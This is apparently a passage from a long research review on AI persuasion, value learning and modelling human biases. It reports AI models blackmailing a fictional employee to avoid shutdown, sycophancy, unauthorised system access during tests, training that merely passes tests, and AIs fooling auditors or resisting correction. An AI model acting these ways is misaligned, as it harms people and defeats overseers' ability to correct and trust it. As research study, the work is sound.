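This is partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never saw it do so, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. But the estimated effect was still only 0.068 among people whose chatbot did argue its side because of the experiment. Even then, they saw little of the argument. A typical conversation included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one.

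Users in the quiet persuasion group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed its users harder would probably lose more of them.

Covert persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject the chatbot was promoting. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to chatbots about social media, and secretly told some of the chatbots to present it favourably. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

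Even large persuasive effects fade within months. Hackenburg and colleagues ran contests between AI and human persuaders, then contacted the participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In a separate experiment, an AI raised more than three times as much for Save the Children as professional canvassers did, but four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would make the effects last.

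Another reason for calm is that persuasion leaves people free to disagree. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) says persuasion differs from manipulation because it gives people reasons they can inspect and reject. The distinction is sound, but it protects people less than it seems to if they can't tell which of an AI's 37 claims are false.

The sceptical evidence is strong on whether a company could shift millions of voters with a few subtle messages, but weaker on other kinds of influence. Velez and colleagues kept the chatbot's instructions mild, did not train it to persuade, and tested one political issue for two months. Linch also counts building relationships, capturing attention and shaping preferences as influence, and a text debate hardly measures these. *Tailored to you* (2026) gives some reason to study them. In this five-day experiment with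 992 people, those who received advice from a personalised model differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. An AI that people confide in could learn more about them with each conversation.

An AI's limited opportunities to persuade people also protect some of them better than others. A voter may never mention basic income to a chatbot, but developers who are deciding whether to correct an AI may have to discuss that decision with it, repeatedly and at length. Hackenburg and colleagues list the people who audit AI systems among those whom a misaligned AI might try to persuade. Expertise may help them a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew the issue fairly well and 7.0 among those who knew less.

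## Language models that know human values without being bound by them

Language models learn from text in which people describe both what they did and what they think of it, whereas a video recommender sees only what people watch and has to guess what they regret. In a forum thread, for example, someone may admit to buying another chocolate bar at the till, complain about their lack of willpower, and get replies blaming the supermarket. A model that learns to predict such threads learns about people's behaviour, biases and values together. So an AI need not follow the order that Gorman and Armstrong feared, mastering people's behaviour well before it can tell what they want.

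The proof that behaviour alone doesn't reveal preferences still applies, because writing is a form of behaviour. But text is full of normative assumptions, since people constantly tell one another what counts as a mistake. A model that predicts text well can reproduce these judgements, including those of a salesman who thinks impulse buyers deserve what they get. Predicting text doesn't determine whose judgements the model will act on.

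### Barnett's argument

In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that language models have shown part of the alignment problem to be easier than expected by Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about advanced AI. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, a person wishes for their mother to be further from the middle of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares used the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room, and called it a "pretty realistic" depiction of AI.

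Barnett separates understanding human values from specifying them. An AI that understands them might lie about them or say nothing. To specify them, developers need a function that gives roughly an ordinary person's judgment of any outcome they ask about. Barnett thinks GPT-4 was already close to this, because it gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He argues that developers would soon have an adequate description of human values to put into a machine, whether or not they knew how to make the machine pursue it. He does not claim that GPT-4 cared about those values.

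The usual reply is that "the genie knows but doesn't care". MIRI's researchers say they always expected an advanced AI to understand people, and Soares has said that most of the difficulty is in getting a powerful AI to pursue any chosen goal at all. Barnett accepts that they always thought this was hard, but he quotes them treating the specification of the goal as hard too, including Soares's remark that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". He also thinks people misread the Bensinger essay that the slogan comes from. The genie in that essay cares very much about its instructions, but the programmers wrote them badly.

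In 2010, Yudkowsky approved of a reader's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that had been right, developers facing Bostrom's timing problem would have had almost no time to install the right values. Bensinger has since conceded that he and Yudkowsky did not expect AI to handle language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early. This early progress gave developers more time.

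Another reply to Barnett is that an AI searching hard for the best plan will exploit errors in the description of human values it receives. Suppose a model judges outcomes as well as a thoughtful person, except that for one plan in 10,000 it rates a dreadful outcome as superb. Someone who asks it about three plans has a 0.03 per cent chance of meeting such an error. A powerful planner that searches 100,000 plans for the highest score will find about ten of these errors and choose one of them. This seems a good reason not to give a superintelligence a present-day model's judgements as its goal. It is a weaker objection to Barnett's historical claim, because the genie and the broom failed at tasks that needed only ordinary common sense.

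### Moral knowledge and moral conduct

If knowing values and acting on them were the same thing, models that did well on tests of moral knowledge would also behave better. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations that bear on this, although its main question was whether improvements on safety tests are just improvements in general capability. Its main results cover 26 chat models of that period, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3, which are now far behind the best.

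They first gave each model a capability score. They took its results on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test to have the same average and spread. They then found the weighted combination of tests on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. This single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation between chat models. Finally, they compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety test, using Spearman's correlation:

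ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that two neighbours swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. ρ is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when they are opposite. Ren and colleagues reversed the scores on safety tests where necessary so that a higher score always meant safer.

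| Test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Good answers in conversation, as graded by a language model | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning users' votes against other models | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
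| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another, so a model's rank in ethics was at least as predictable from its general ability as its rank in most other subjects. Moral knowledge rose with general ability, but moral conduct did not, and the more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from propensity, but warn against relying on that distinction without measuring each new test. The warning is fair, since only two of their tests measured moral conduct directly and the models differed little on one of them, MACHIAVELLI.

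Training models on human ratings may make sycophancy worse. simonskade, in *[Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, describes a simplified chatbot in which one component, the critic, learns to predict the rating that each possible answer will get. The critic might learn to favour honesty by checking answers against what the chatbot believes, or it might check them against what the chatbot thinks the rater believes. The two checks are about equally simple. But if the rater is wrong about 10 questions in every 100 and marks down any answer they disagree with, the honest chatbot pleases the rater 90 times and the flattering one 100 times, so training favours flattery.

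Knowledge of people can help an AI influence them once it has a goal, but it can also affect which goal the AI acquires, because an AI that models its raters well can flatter them precisely. simonskade points out that current language models have no separate critic and begin by imitating human reasoning, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. It is unclear how long that will last under heavier reinforcement learning.

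The negative correlations describe models as companies happened to train them, and companies can train differently, so the correlations also don't mean that capability has to make conduct worse. *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (Anthropic, 2026) reports an experiment in which the company's model Claude worked alone on 10 categories of alignment failure, including privacy violations. For each category, Claude searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models. In all 10, it found a fix that improved scores on the chosen tests without reducing the models' capabilities, though better scores on those tests may not mean better behaviour elsewhere.

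### Training Claude on reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) studied that problem using fictional dilemmas in which an AI can reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, an AI working through a company's emails learns that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, and that he is having an affair. Models that chose to threaten Kyle often reasoned about it in writing first. One wrote that "using personal information as leverage could be considered blackmail", and went ahead because being wiped would stop it from serving its assigned goal. That model could identify blackmail, and it understood how a married man would react to the threat. Its knowledge of morality did not stop it from using what it knew about people to threaten him.

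The researchers gave older Claude models different kinds of extra training, then measured how often the models misbehaved in three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The figures below are for Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
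| The same, with the AI explaining its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

Thousands of examples of the right choice had surprisingly little effect, while examples of good reasons for that choice had much more. Conversations in which the AI only gave advice worked as well as a data set 28 times the size. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, and when the researchers skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19 per cent.

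Kutasov and colleagues also tried selecting examples with the reward model Anthropic used in training on human feedback, but this worked even less well than the plain examples. They think the reward model, like Claude, was poor at recognising good behaviour in these situations. Developers who rely on a learned model of human preferences can therefore pass its gaps on to the AI.

Another experiment used documents instead of conversations. Some were stories about AIs that behave admirably, and others discussed Anthropic's constitution for Claude. *Claude's Constitution* describes it as the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, but also says that Claude might not always live up to it. Together, the documents cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

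The researchers think this happened because Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. In their account, a model acting alone in a dramatic situation fell back on what it had learned about AIs from human text. That text also teaches models human values, but much of what it contains about AIs is science fiction in which they behave badly. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

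Models that remembered the constitution better after this training did tend to blackmail less, which suggests that an AI's moral knowledge has some influence on its conduct. But further reinforcement learning improved their recall of the constitution without improving their open-ended answers about values. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a later model with much better safety training, answered differently depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

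### Behaviour outside the test

Training on dilemmas like those in the test made the test much less informative. It reduced misbehaviour there, but separate automated audits of a broader range of situations showed no such improvement. The clearest example among released models is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test after training on such dilemmas, but misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. The models that had learned by giving advice did better on the audits as well. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that direct training is risky because it hides misalignment without removing much of it.

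Seven months later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a more pessimistic general assessment. Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because *Teaching Claude Why* shows that some methods carry over to new situations better than others, but not that any carries over far enough. Its experiments also mostly used small and medium-sized models.

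Lindsey also expects a model's reasons to become harder to check. The model that blackmailed Kyle wrote down its reasons, so readers could see what had gone wrong. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team is therefore working more on methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

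Not all of these failures were in fictional scenarios. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another from its own testing. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The model in the blackmail scenario reasoned similarly. Presumably these models could also have explained why breaking into a stranger's computer is wrong.

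Language models also behave well in a great deal of ordinary use. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most language models of the time "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about later ones. The essay predates the incidents of 2026, but those came from unusual tests, and a model can be helpful in millions of conversations and still fail when it is working alone towards a goal. Situations where a model works alone matter more to Gorman and Armstrong's argument, because an AI that is gaining power will meet circumstances that its developers never tested.

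### What is left of the original argument

The premise that language models weaken most is that developers must supply normative assumptions piece by piece. Nobody had to tell Claude separately about regret, drunkenness and red-faced shouting. Anthropic could write a general statement of values and rely on the model to interpret it. Training on three million tokens of advice about other people's dilemmas also changed how the model handled its own dilemmas.

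Aligning an AI still takes slow trial and error, but the work now lies in getting the AI to act on what people value rather than in telling it what they value. Anthropic released one model that blackmailed people in tests, then one that had learned mainly to pass those tests, and only then one that behaved well more generally. All three models already knew a great deal about people. So the conclusion that an AI can be powerful while misaligned still holds, even though one of its premises now looks doubtful for this kind of system.

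An AI must still know what people want before it can aim for it, though this is much less of an obstacle than it was. Gorman and Armstrong advise that an AI may need to know most or all human preferences before anyone deploys it freely, but that would offer little protection against a model that knows them and blackmails people anyway. Behaviour alone still doesn't reveal preferences, which matters most for systems that learn from clicks and purchases, and less for those that can read what people say about their purchases afterwards. None of the experiments on Claude tested whether predicting people gives an AI power over them.

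### Can anyone measure which is faster?

Testing the claim that power grows faster than alignment seems to require a common scale. Spearman's correlation cannot provide one, because it uses only how the models rank on each test. Suppose five successive models score 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95 on a test of capability, and 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64 on a test of conduct. The correlation is 1, and it would still be 1 if the two sets of scores were swapped.

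Comparing the sizes of the gains doesn't help much either. When misbehaviour falls from 22 to 1 per cent, bad conduct has fallen by 95 per cent and good conduct has risen by 27 per cent, from 78 to 99. Neither figure is more correct, and neither can be compared with a gain in mathematics. Ren and colleagues rescaled every test to the same spread, which makes the numbers look comparable, but the spread depends on which models are in the sample.

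We could get around this by comparing dates, asking whether an AI becomes able to talk its developers out of a correction before they can show that it would accept one in an unfamiliar situation. That requires two thresholds but no common unit. The second threshold is the difficult one, because Kutasov and colleagues say their audits cannot yet rule out situations in which even Opus 4.5 would take catastrophic action on its own.

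In principle, expected harm puts an AI's conduct and its power on one scale by multiplying the chance that it misbehaves by the damage it could do. If the chance falls from 22 to 1 per cent while the possible damage grows a hundredfold, expected harm rises about four and a half times, from 0.22 to 1. Ren and colleagues similarly note that more capable models also know more about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so overall risk can grow while most safety scores improve. But the 1 per cent figure comes from three fictional scenarios, and the calculation depends on the rate in the situations a more powerful AI will actually face.

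## Which kinds of information to supply

Even if developers can't measure whether an AI's power is growing faster than its alignment, they can choose what it learns about people. The developers of a shopping assistant could give it statements of what our shopper wants, the shopper's receipts, research on the mistakes shoppers make, a profile of this shopper, or an account of how they train and grade it. All five could help it infer what the shopper wants (R). The first four could also help it predict what the shopper will do (π), and the account of its training could help it predict what the developers will do.

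Gorman and Armstrong think it safest, other things being equal, for an AI to know as much as possible about what people want and as little as possible about their behaviour and biases. For an AI with its own goals and limited means, they consider knowledge of biases more dangerous than knowledge of behaviour, and they illustrate this with a simulated video recommender. They conclude that an AI should learn values directly, rather than first learning biases and then deducing values from behaviour.

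Much of the research on inverse reinforcement learning instead favours teaching an AI about people's biases, because an AI that learns from behaviour can get a badly wrong idea of what people want if its model of their biases is poor. Gorman and Armstrong worry about what an AI might do to people, while these researchers worry about whether it will pursue the right goals. Both worries are reasonable, but knowledge of biases can reduce the second risk while increasing the first.

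### When a labelled preference is enough

A labelled preference is marked as something the person wants, so the AI doesn't have to interpret it as one more piece of behaviour. In the chocolate auction, the label "prefers milk" would leave only two of the six explanations. They differ in whether the bidder has an anchoring bias or enjoys naming numbers close to one just heard, but an AI choosing a bar as a gift should pick milk either way, so it needs no model of anchoring. Trusting the label is still a normative assumption, but most people would accept it.

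Now suppose the AI is shopping for the bidder and needs to know how much to spend. Just after the announcer says 60, the bidder writes down that a milk bar is worth €50, and the AI receives this as a labelled valuation. The shop charges €45. If anchoring added the usual €10, the bar is worth only €40 to the bidder, so buying it wastes €5. To correct the label, the AI has to know that anchoring exists, whether it raised or lowered the valuation, and by roughly how much.

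The developers could avoid this problem by asking for the valuation before anyone mentions a number. To think of this, they would need to know about anchoring, but the AI wouldn't need to. This works only for biases that developers know about and can remove. People find it hard, for example, to rate things of very different importance consistently on one scale, and they may not notice when they do it badly.

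Developers can also give the model of biases to a separate system that checks the labels. In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a language model acts as a judge and estimates the probability, D, that a bias produced a rater's choice. The training process then gives that choice its own value of β, the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann formula:

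β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the level of suspicion at which a label starts to lose much of its weight, and k controls how sharply it does so. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a choice with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98, and one with D = 0.9 gets 0.02, so the suspect choice has very little influence on what the model learns.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger 29 kinds of bias. In one well-known example, people read about Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers simulated raters who chose the biased answer three times out of four. The model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time before training, 1.8 per cent after the usual training on these labels, and 67.6 per cent after training with the adjusted weights.

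The improvement depended on whether the judge could recognise the bias. For the 21 kinds of bias it identified with more than 85 per cent accuracy, the adjusted weights raised the score by over 80 percentage points. For the four kinds on which it did little better than guessing, the gain was at most one point. The questions also had known best answers, unlike the question of how much chocolate our shopper should buy. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism, and they defend doing so only for biases that psychologists have documented over many years.

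Labels can mislead even when raters make no reasoning errors. Suppose that 60 raters prefer answer A by one point each, and 40 prefer answer B by five points each. Comparisons favour A by 60 to 40, but B would give more total satisfaction, by 200 points to 60. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) therefore warns designers not to treat scores learned from comparisons as expected utilities. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), pooling raters' answers also doesn't produce a neutral "human preference", because the result depends on who the raters were and how the method combines their answers. Raters' state while they work may also push their labels in a consistent direction, though *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) presents this as a plausible, testable idea rather than an established effect.

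### Why behaviour needs a model of mistakes

Records of behaviour are far more plentiful than labels, but they are ambiguous in the same way as the auction. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of Alice, who sets out towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. The paper's model allows for a person who discounts anything delayed by dividing its value by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience.

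Suppose, using invented figures, that k is 1, the café is worth 10 and doughnuts are worth 6. The nearer doughnut shop is five steps from Alice's starting point, the one on her route to the café is six, and the café is eight. At the start, the café's discounted value is 10/9, or 1.11, and the two shops' are 1.00 and 0.86, so she heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, the discounted value of the doughnuts is 6 and that of the café, two steps further on, is 10/3, or 3.33. She goes in, although she still values the café more when delay is ignored.

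The researchers also gave their model three episodes in which someone chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to a preference for the café, whereas a model that allowed only random error inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 people who saw the same episodes, 27 (54 per cent) thought the person preferred the café. That is close to an even split, so it is stronger evidence that people find the case ambiguous than that they agree with the model. Evans and colleagues want a better standard for judging such inferences than other people's guesses.

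To conclude that Alice prefers the café, an AI has to estimate how easily doughnuts tempt her. A doughnut company could use the same estimate to decide where to open its next shop.

People have many biases besides impatience, and assuming the wrong one can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. But an AI that blamed impatience might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so that the student could write it again.

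Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grid mazes, including impatient, overconfident and short-sighted ones, and trained a neural network to imitate how each demonstrator turned rewards into actions. In one version, they first trained the network on 7,000 mazes with known rewards, which are in effect labelled preferences. In another, they gave it no known rewards but started it out as a nearly rational planner. They measured how well someone would do by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the best possible result.

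Averaged over all the demonstrators, the network with known rewards scored 89.5 per cent and the one that started out nearly rational scored 86.4. Assuming Boltzmann rationality gave 79.7, and assuming perfect rationality gave 67.0. Learning the bias therefore helped, but the network was an imprecise planner, and Shah and colleagues thought this imprecision cost more than learning the bias gained. They based that judgement on the perfectly rational demonstrator, whose results also show how little good predictions reveal about preferences:

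| Method | Actions predicted correctly in new mazes | Score using the inferred rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner with no starting assumption | 72% | 3% |
| Learned planner that started nearly rational | 64% | 89% |
| Learned planner with known rewards | 62% | 87% |
| Exact planner that assumed near-rationality | 26% | 98% |

The best predictor had learned almost nothing about what the demonstrator wanted, while the worst had learned nearly everything. This is partly because several actions are often equally good, so an AI can know the goal and still predict the wrong one. The exact planner was also fragile, and its score fell to 9 per cent when the rational demonstrator sometimes made random errors.

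These results complicate Gorman and Armstrong's advice to supply as much as possible about preferences and as little as possible about biases. Known rewards helped the network learn the demonstrators' planners, so an AI with both labels and records of behaviour can work out biases that nobody told it about. It may not need much behaviour to do so. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who tended to overlook certain vehicles, using traffic scenes recorded from real roads. Given the drivers' goals, the researchers' method recovered these habits of attention from about 12 minutes of driving per simulated driver. They have not yet shown that it can do this for real drivers.

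In a simpler driving game, the researchers also added a reward for driving over ice to try to explain the behaviour of a driver who tended to ignore it. The resulting model drove more erratically than the original driver and sometimes missed the destination. Habits of ignoring ice or traffic cones were easier to recover than a habit of ignoring parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that drivers usually paid attention to parked cars whatever their habits.

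### How good does the model of biases have to be?

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human biases. Because nobody knows a real person's true reward function, *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with eight kinds of bias and varied what the AI assumed about them. An AI that treated a systematic bias as random error could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

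When the AI had the right model, however, biased people could reveal more about their preferences than rational people did. One experiment simulated drivers with four equally likely sets of preferences, so identifying the right one took two bits of information. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever their preferences, which revealed less than 0.01 bits. A driver who planned only three steps ahead merged if they cared little about speed but left the road to overtake if they cared a lot, which revealed about one bit. A bias can make people with different preferences act differently where rational people would all act the same. In a set of randomly generated problems, seven of the eight biases made preferences easier to infer at some strength.

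In many cases, an AI that knew only the type of bias, not its strength, did better than one that assumed errors were random. Chan and colleagues caution that an AI still needs a precise model to learn more from biased people than from rational ones.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much damage a slightly wrong model can do. They proved that where people can choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be as close to the person's real behaviour as we like and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But to produce this error, the person has to depart from the model at exactly the actions that the AI observes, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Under a further condition, the researchers proved a reassuring limit:

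expected squared error in R ≤ (2/c) × D

D measures how far the model's predictions are, on average, from the person's real behaviour in the situations they encounter, and c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the reward. If c is 0.5 and D is 0.02, the error is at most 0.08, and halving D halves this limit. The condition requires, among other things, that someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla because chocolate becomes more rewarding. Most of us would expect this of people, though Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which the condition fails.

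They also tested the idea with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to allow too little for gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The AI had to infer the pad's location from their flying. Its estimate improved steadily as its model of the players came closer to how they really flew.

This is more encouraging than Skalse and Abate's proof that a tiny mistake about how someone discounts the future can ruin the inference. The results differ partly because Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one correct reward function. In their experiments, the unknown part of the reward was a single number, such as the position of the pad. Our shopper's goals in life are more complicated, so Skalse and Abate's proof is probably the better guide to what could go wrong in inferring them.

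The experiments give good reason to use a model of biases when an AI must learn from behaviour, and they suggest that even a rough model is often worth having. But none of them tested what an AI with other goals would do with such a model. That depends partly on what an exploiter needs to know. A seller who wants higher bids only has to notice that bids rise by €10 after the announcer says 60. An AI that serves the bidder also has to know whether the bidder is making a mistake or enjoying a game, which doesn't matter to the seller.

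Records of behaviour can therefore give an exploiter most of what it needs, which weakens the claim that knowledge of biases is more dangerous than knowledge of behaviour. The claim is more convincing when the AI has few records, because one that understands impulse buying can exploit impulse buying even in a shop it has never observed.

### Should an AI rely on psychology research?

In 2021, Armstrong suggested that an AI take a collection of psychology research as roughly true. This seems to conflict with the warning that Gorman and Armstrong gave a year later, because such a collection would describe in detail how people go wrong.

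The conflict is smaller if we separate the measurements in the research from its normative assumptions. In a study of anchoring, the measurement might be that people bid €10 more for chocolate after seeing a high random number, and the normative assumption is that the number has no bearing on what the chocolate is worth. The measurement helps an AI whether it wants to serve the bidder or exploit them, but the assumption is mainly useful for serving them. Developers could give an AI the normative assumptions together with labelled preferences, and add the measurements only once it acts well on the labels. The separation won't be perfect, because an AI that learns that random numbers shouldn't affect prices can guess that they do.

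Armstrong's suggestion makes sense for an AI that its developers are still teaching to serve people, because the research would bring it closer to the right goal. The later warning applies in full to an AI with other goals, and developers may not know which kind they have.

Current language models are trained on a great deal of psychology, so withholding it would mean filtering their training text. Without filtering, developers can only decide how much weight to tell the model to give the research. The research probably adds less to such a model's power than detailed records would. A psychologist who had read every paper on impulse buying might predict our shopper's next basket less accurately than a simple statistical program with a year of their receipts.

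### Profiles of individuals

An AI could infer from general research that Alice may have given in to temptation, but a profile could also tell it how impatient she usually is. That would help the AI decide whether eating the doughnuts was a lapse, and also whether it could tempt her again. Given the finding that knowing the type of bias is often sufficient, developers could compromise by telling an AI that people are impatient without telling it how impatient each person is.

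Some facts about a person, such as whether they are new to something, improve the inference without pointing to a weakness. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of a viewer who tries many kinds of film before discovering that they like thrillers best, so their early choices are a poor guide to their tastes. If an AI can assume only that the viewer's choices improve over time, so that their average shortfall shrinks towards zero, it can still do well by treating the latest choice as the favourite, but it isn't guaranteed to learn how much the viewer values everything else. If it can also assume that the viewer makes Boltzmann-style errors around estimates that settle on the truth, it can learn those values too in the long run.

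The persuasion experiments suggest that a profile may help an AI more in choosing whom to approach than in changing people's minds. Gorman and Armstrong observe that people watch for misuse of facts such as race, sexuality and medical history, and argue that knowledge of biases is dangerous too. A note that someone "buys when tired" is more useful to a chocolate seller than that person's medical record, though it may look harmless by comparison.

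### Facts about training and judging

Knowing how people produced its labels helps an AI interpret them, but it also helps an AI that seeks high ratings deceive its raters. Suppose the raters of a shopping assistant read only the first 200 words of each answer. An assistant that knew this and wanted to learn their preferences would treat the ratings as evidence about those 200 words and stay uncertain about the rest. An assistant that wanted high ratings would instead put its effort into the opening and neglect everything after it.

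It is safer to tell an AI which options the raters chose from, because this reveals little about how to get bad answers past them. People's choices depend on what other options they have, an effect that *DeepHalo* (2026) models with a neural network. An answer that beat one poor alternative may not be one that anybody likes much, and an AI needs to see the alternatives to know this.

To infer what our shopper wants, an AI doesn't need facts about checks and corrections, such as which conversations the developers inspect, or who approves an update and when. These facts mostly help it predict the few people who can correct it. An unfinished AI with a reason to resist correction would find the date of the next update more useful than a million receipts. None of the experiments on reward inference measured this danger, so the case for withholding these facts rests on argument. But withholding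 them should do little harm, because they add almost nothing to the inference.

### The five kinds of information compared

The last column lists what an AI might work out by combining each kind of information with the others.

| Information | Value for inferring R | Value for predicting π | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled preferences | High if the labels are free of bias; otherwise they need correcting | Moderate; higher for people who usually do what they want | Biases, when combined with records of behaviour |
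| Records of behaviour | Low without a model of mistakes | High | Which situations change what people do |
| Research on biases | High when learning from behaviour; low when good labels exist | Moderate; highest in situations with few records | How to exploit people the AI has never observed |
| Profiles of individuals | Moderate; they help to separate lapses and experiments from settled tastes | Low for changing opinions; probably higher for choosing whom to approach | Private facts, and who is vulnerable |
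| Facts about training and judging | Moderate for how people made the labels; almost none for checks and updates | Low for users; high for raters and developers | What the checks miss, and when a correction is coming |

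## Should an AI be kept from modelling people, and can it be?

An AI that is told about people ends up with a human model, however carefully developers choose what to tell it. A human model is any part of the AI that represents how people think, judge or behave. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant ask whether developers should instead try to build powerful AI without one. Gorman and Armstrong would tell an AI about people's preferences but not their biases, but Kumar and Garrabrant are warier of such compromises. They reason that developers should model people very well if doing so is a good idea, and not at all if it is a bad one. They don't consider their case decisive, but they think researchers have neglected the option of not modelling people. Value learning and most other practical proposals for safe AI involve a human model from the start. Research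 that avoids one, such as work on switching an AI off safely or measuring its side effects, is mostly theoretical.

### Whether approval is good evidence

Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a public transport system for a new city. Its developers first run it on made-up cities, including some very odd ones. The designs look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. Should the developers now trust it with the real city?

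People's approval is only a stand-in for what they would want on reflection, and how good a stand-in it is depends partly on whether the AI models people. An AI that knows nothing about its judges can win their approval mainly by designing good transport, but one that understands them can also do so with a bad design whose faults they tend to miss. Similarly, an exam mark is weaker evidence of what a student knows if the student practised on past papers instead of studying the subject.

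Suppose that half of the AI's designs are good, and that the auditors approve 90 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. An approved design is then good 90 per cent of the time, because 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9. If the AI learns what the auditors overlook, so that 80 per cent of its bad designs pass, an approved design is good only 53 per cent of the time. Even if understanding passengers also helped the AI design better systems, and raised the share of good designs to 70 per cent, an approved design would be good only 72 per cent of the time, so the auditors' approval would still be less reliable than before.

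Keeping an AI ignorant of people doesn't fully protect the audit. Developers who find a flaw will change the AI and try again, and after enough rounds they may settle on a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this less worrying because this selection happens only once per round of debugging, whereas an AI with a human model can search every time it runs for designs that please its judges.

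### Bugs and manipulation

A human model can also make programming mistakes more dangerous. Suppose a stray minus sign makes an AI minimise what it should maximise. An AI built to solve puzzles would then avoid solving them, but one whose goal was an accurate description of human values would have the reversed reward function, −R, and pursue whatever people would hate most. A puzzle-solver without limits could still kill people by taking resources they need, but it would have no reason to seek out what they fear. Kumar and Garrabrant therefore claim only that human models raise the likelihood of the very worst outcomes, not of every catastrophe.

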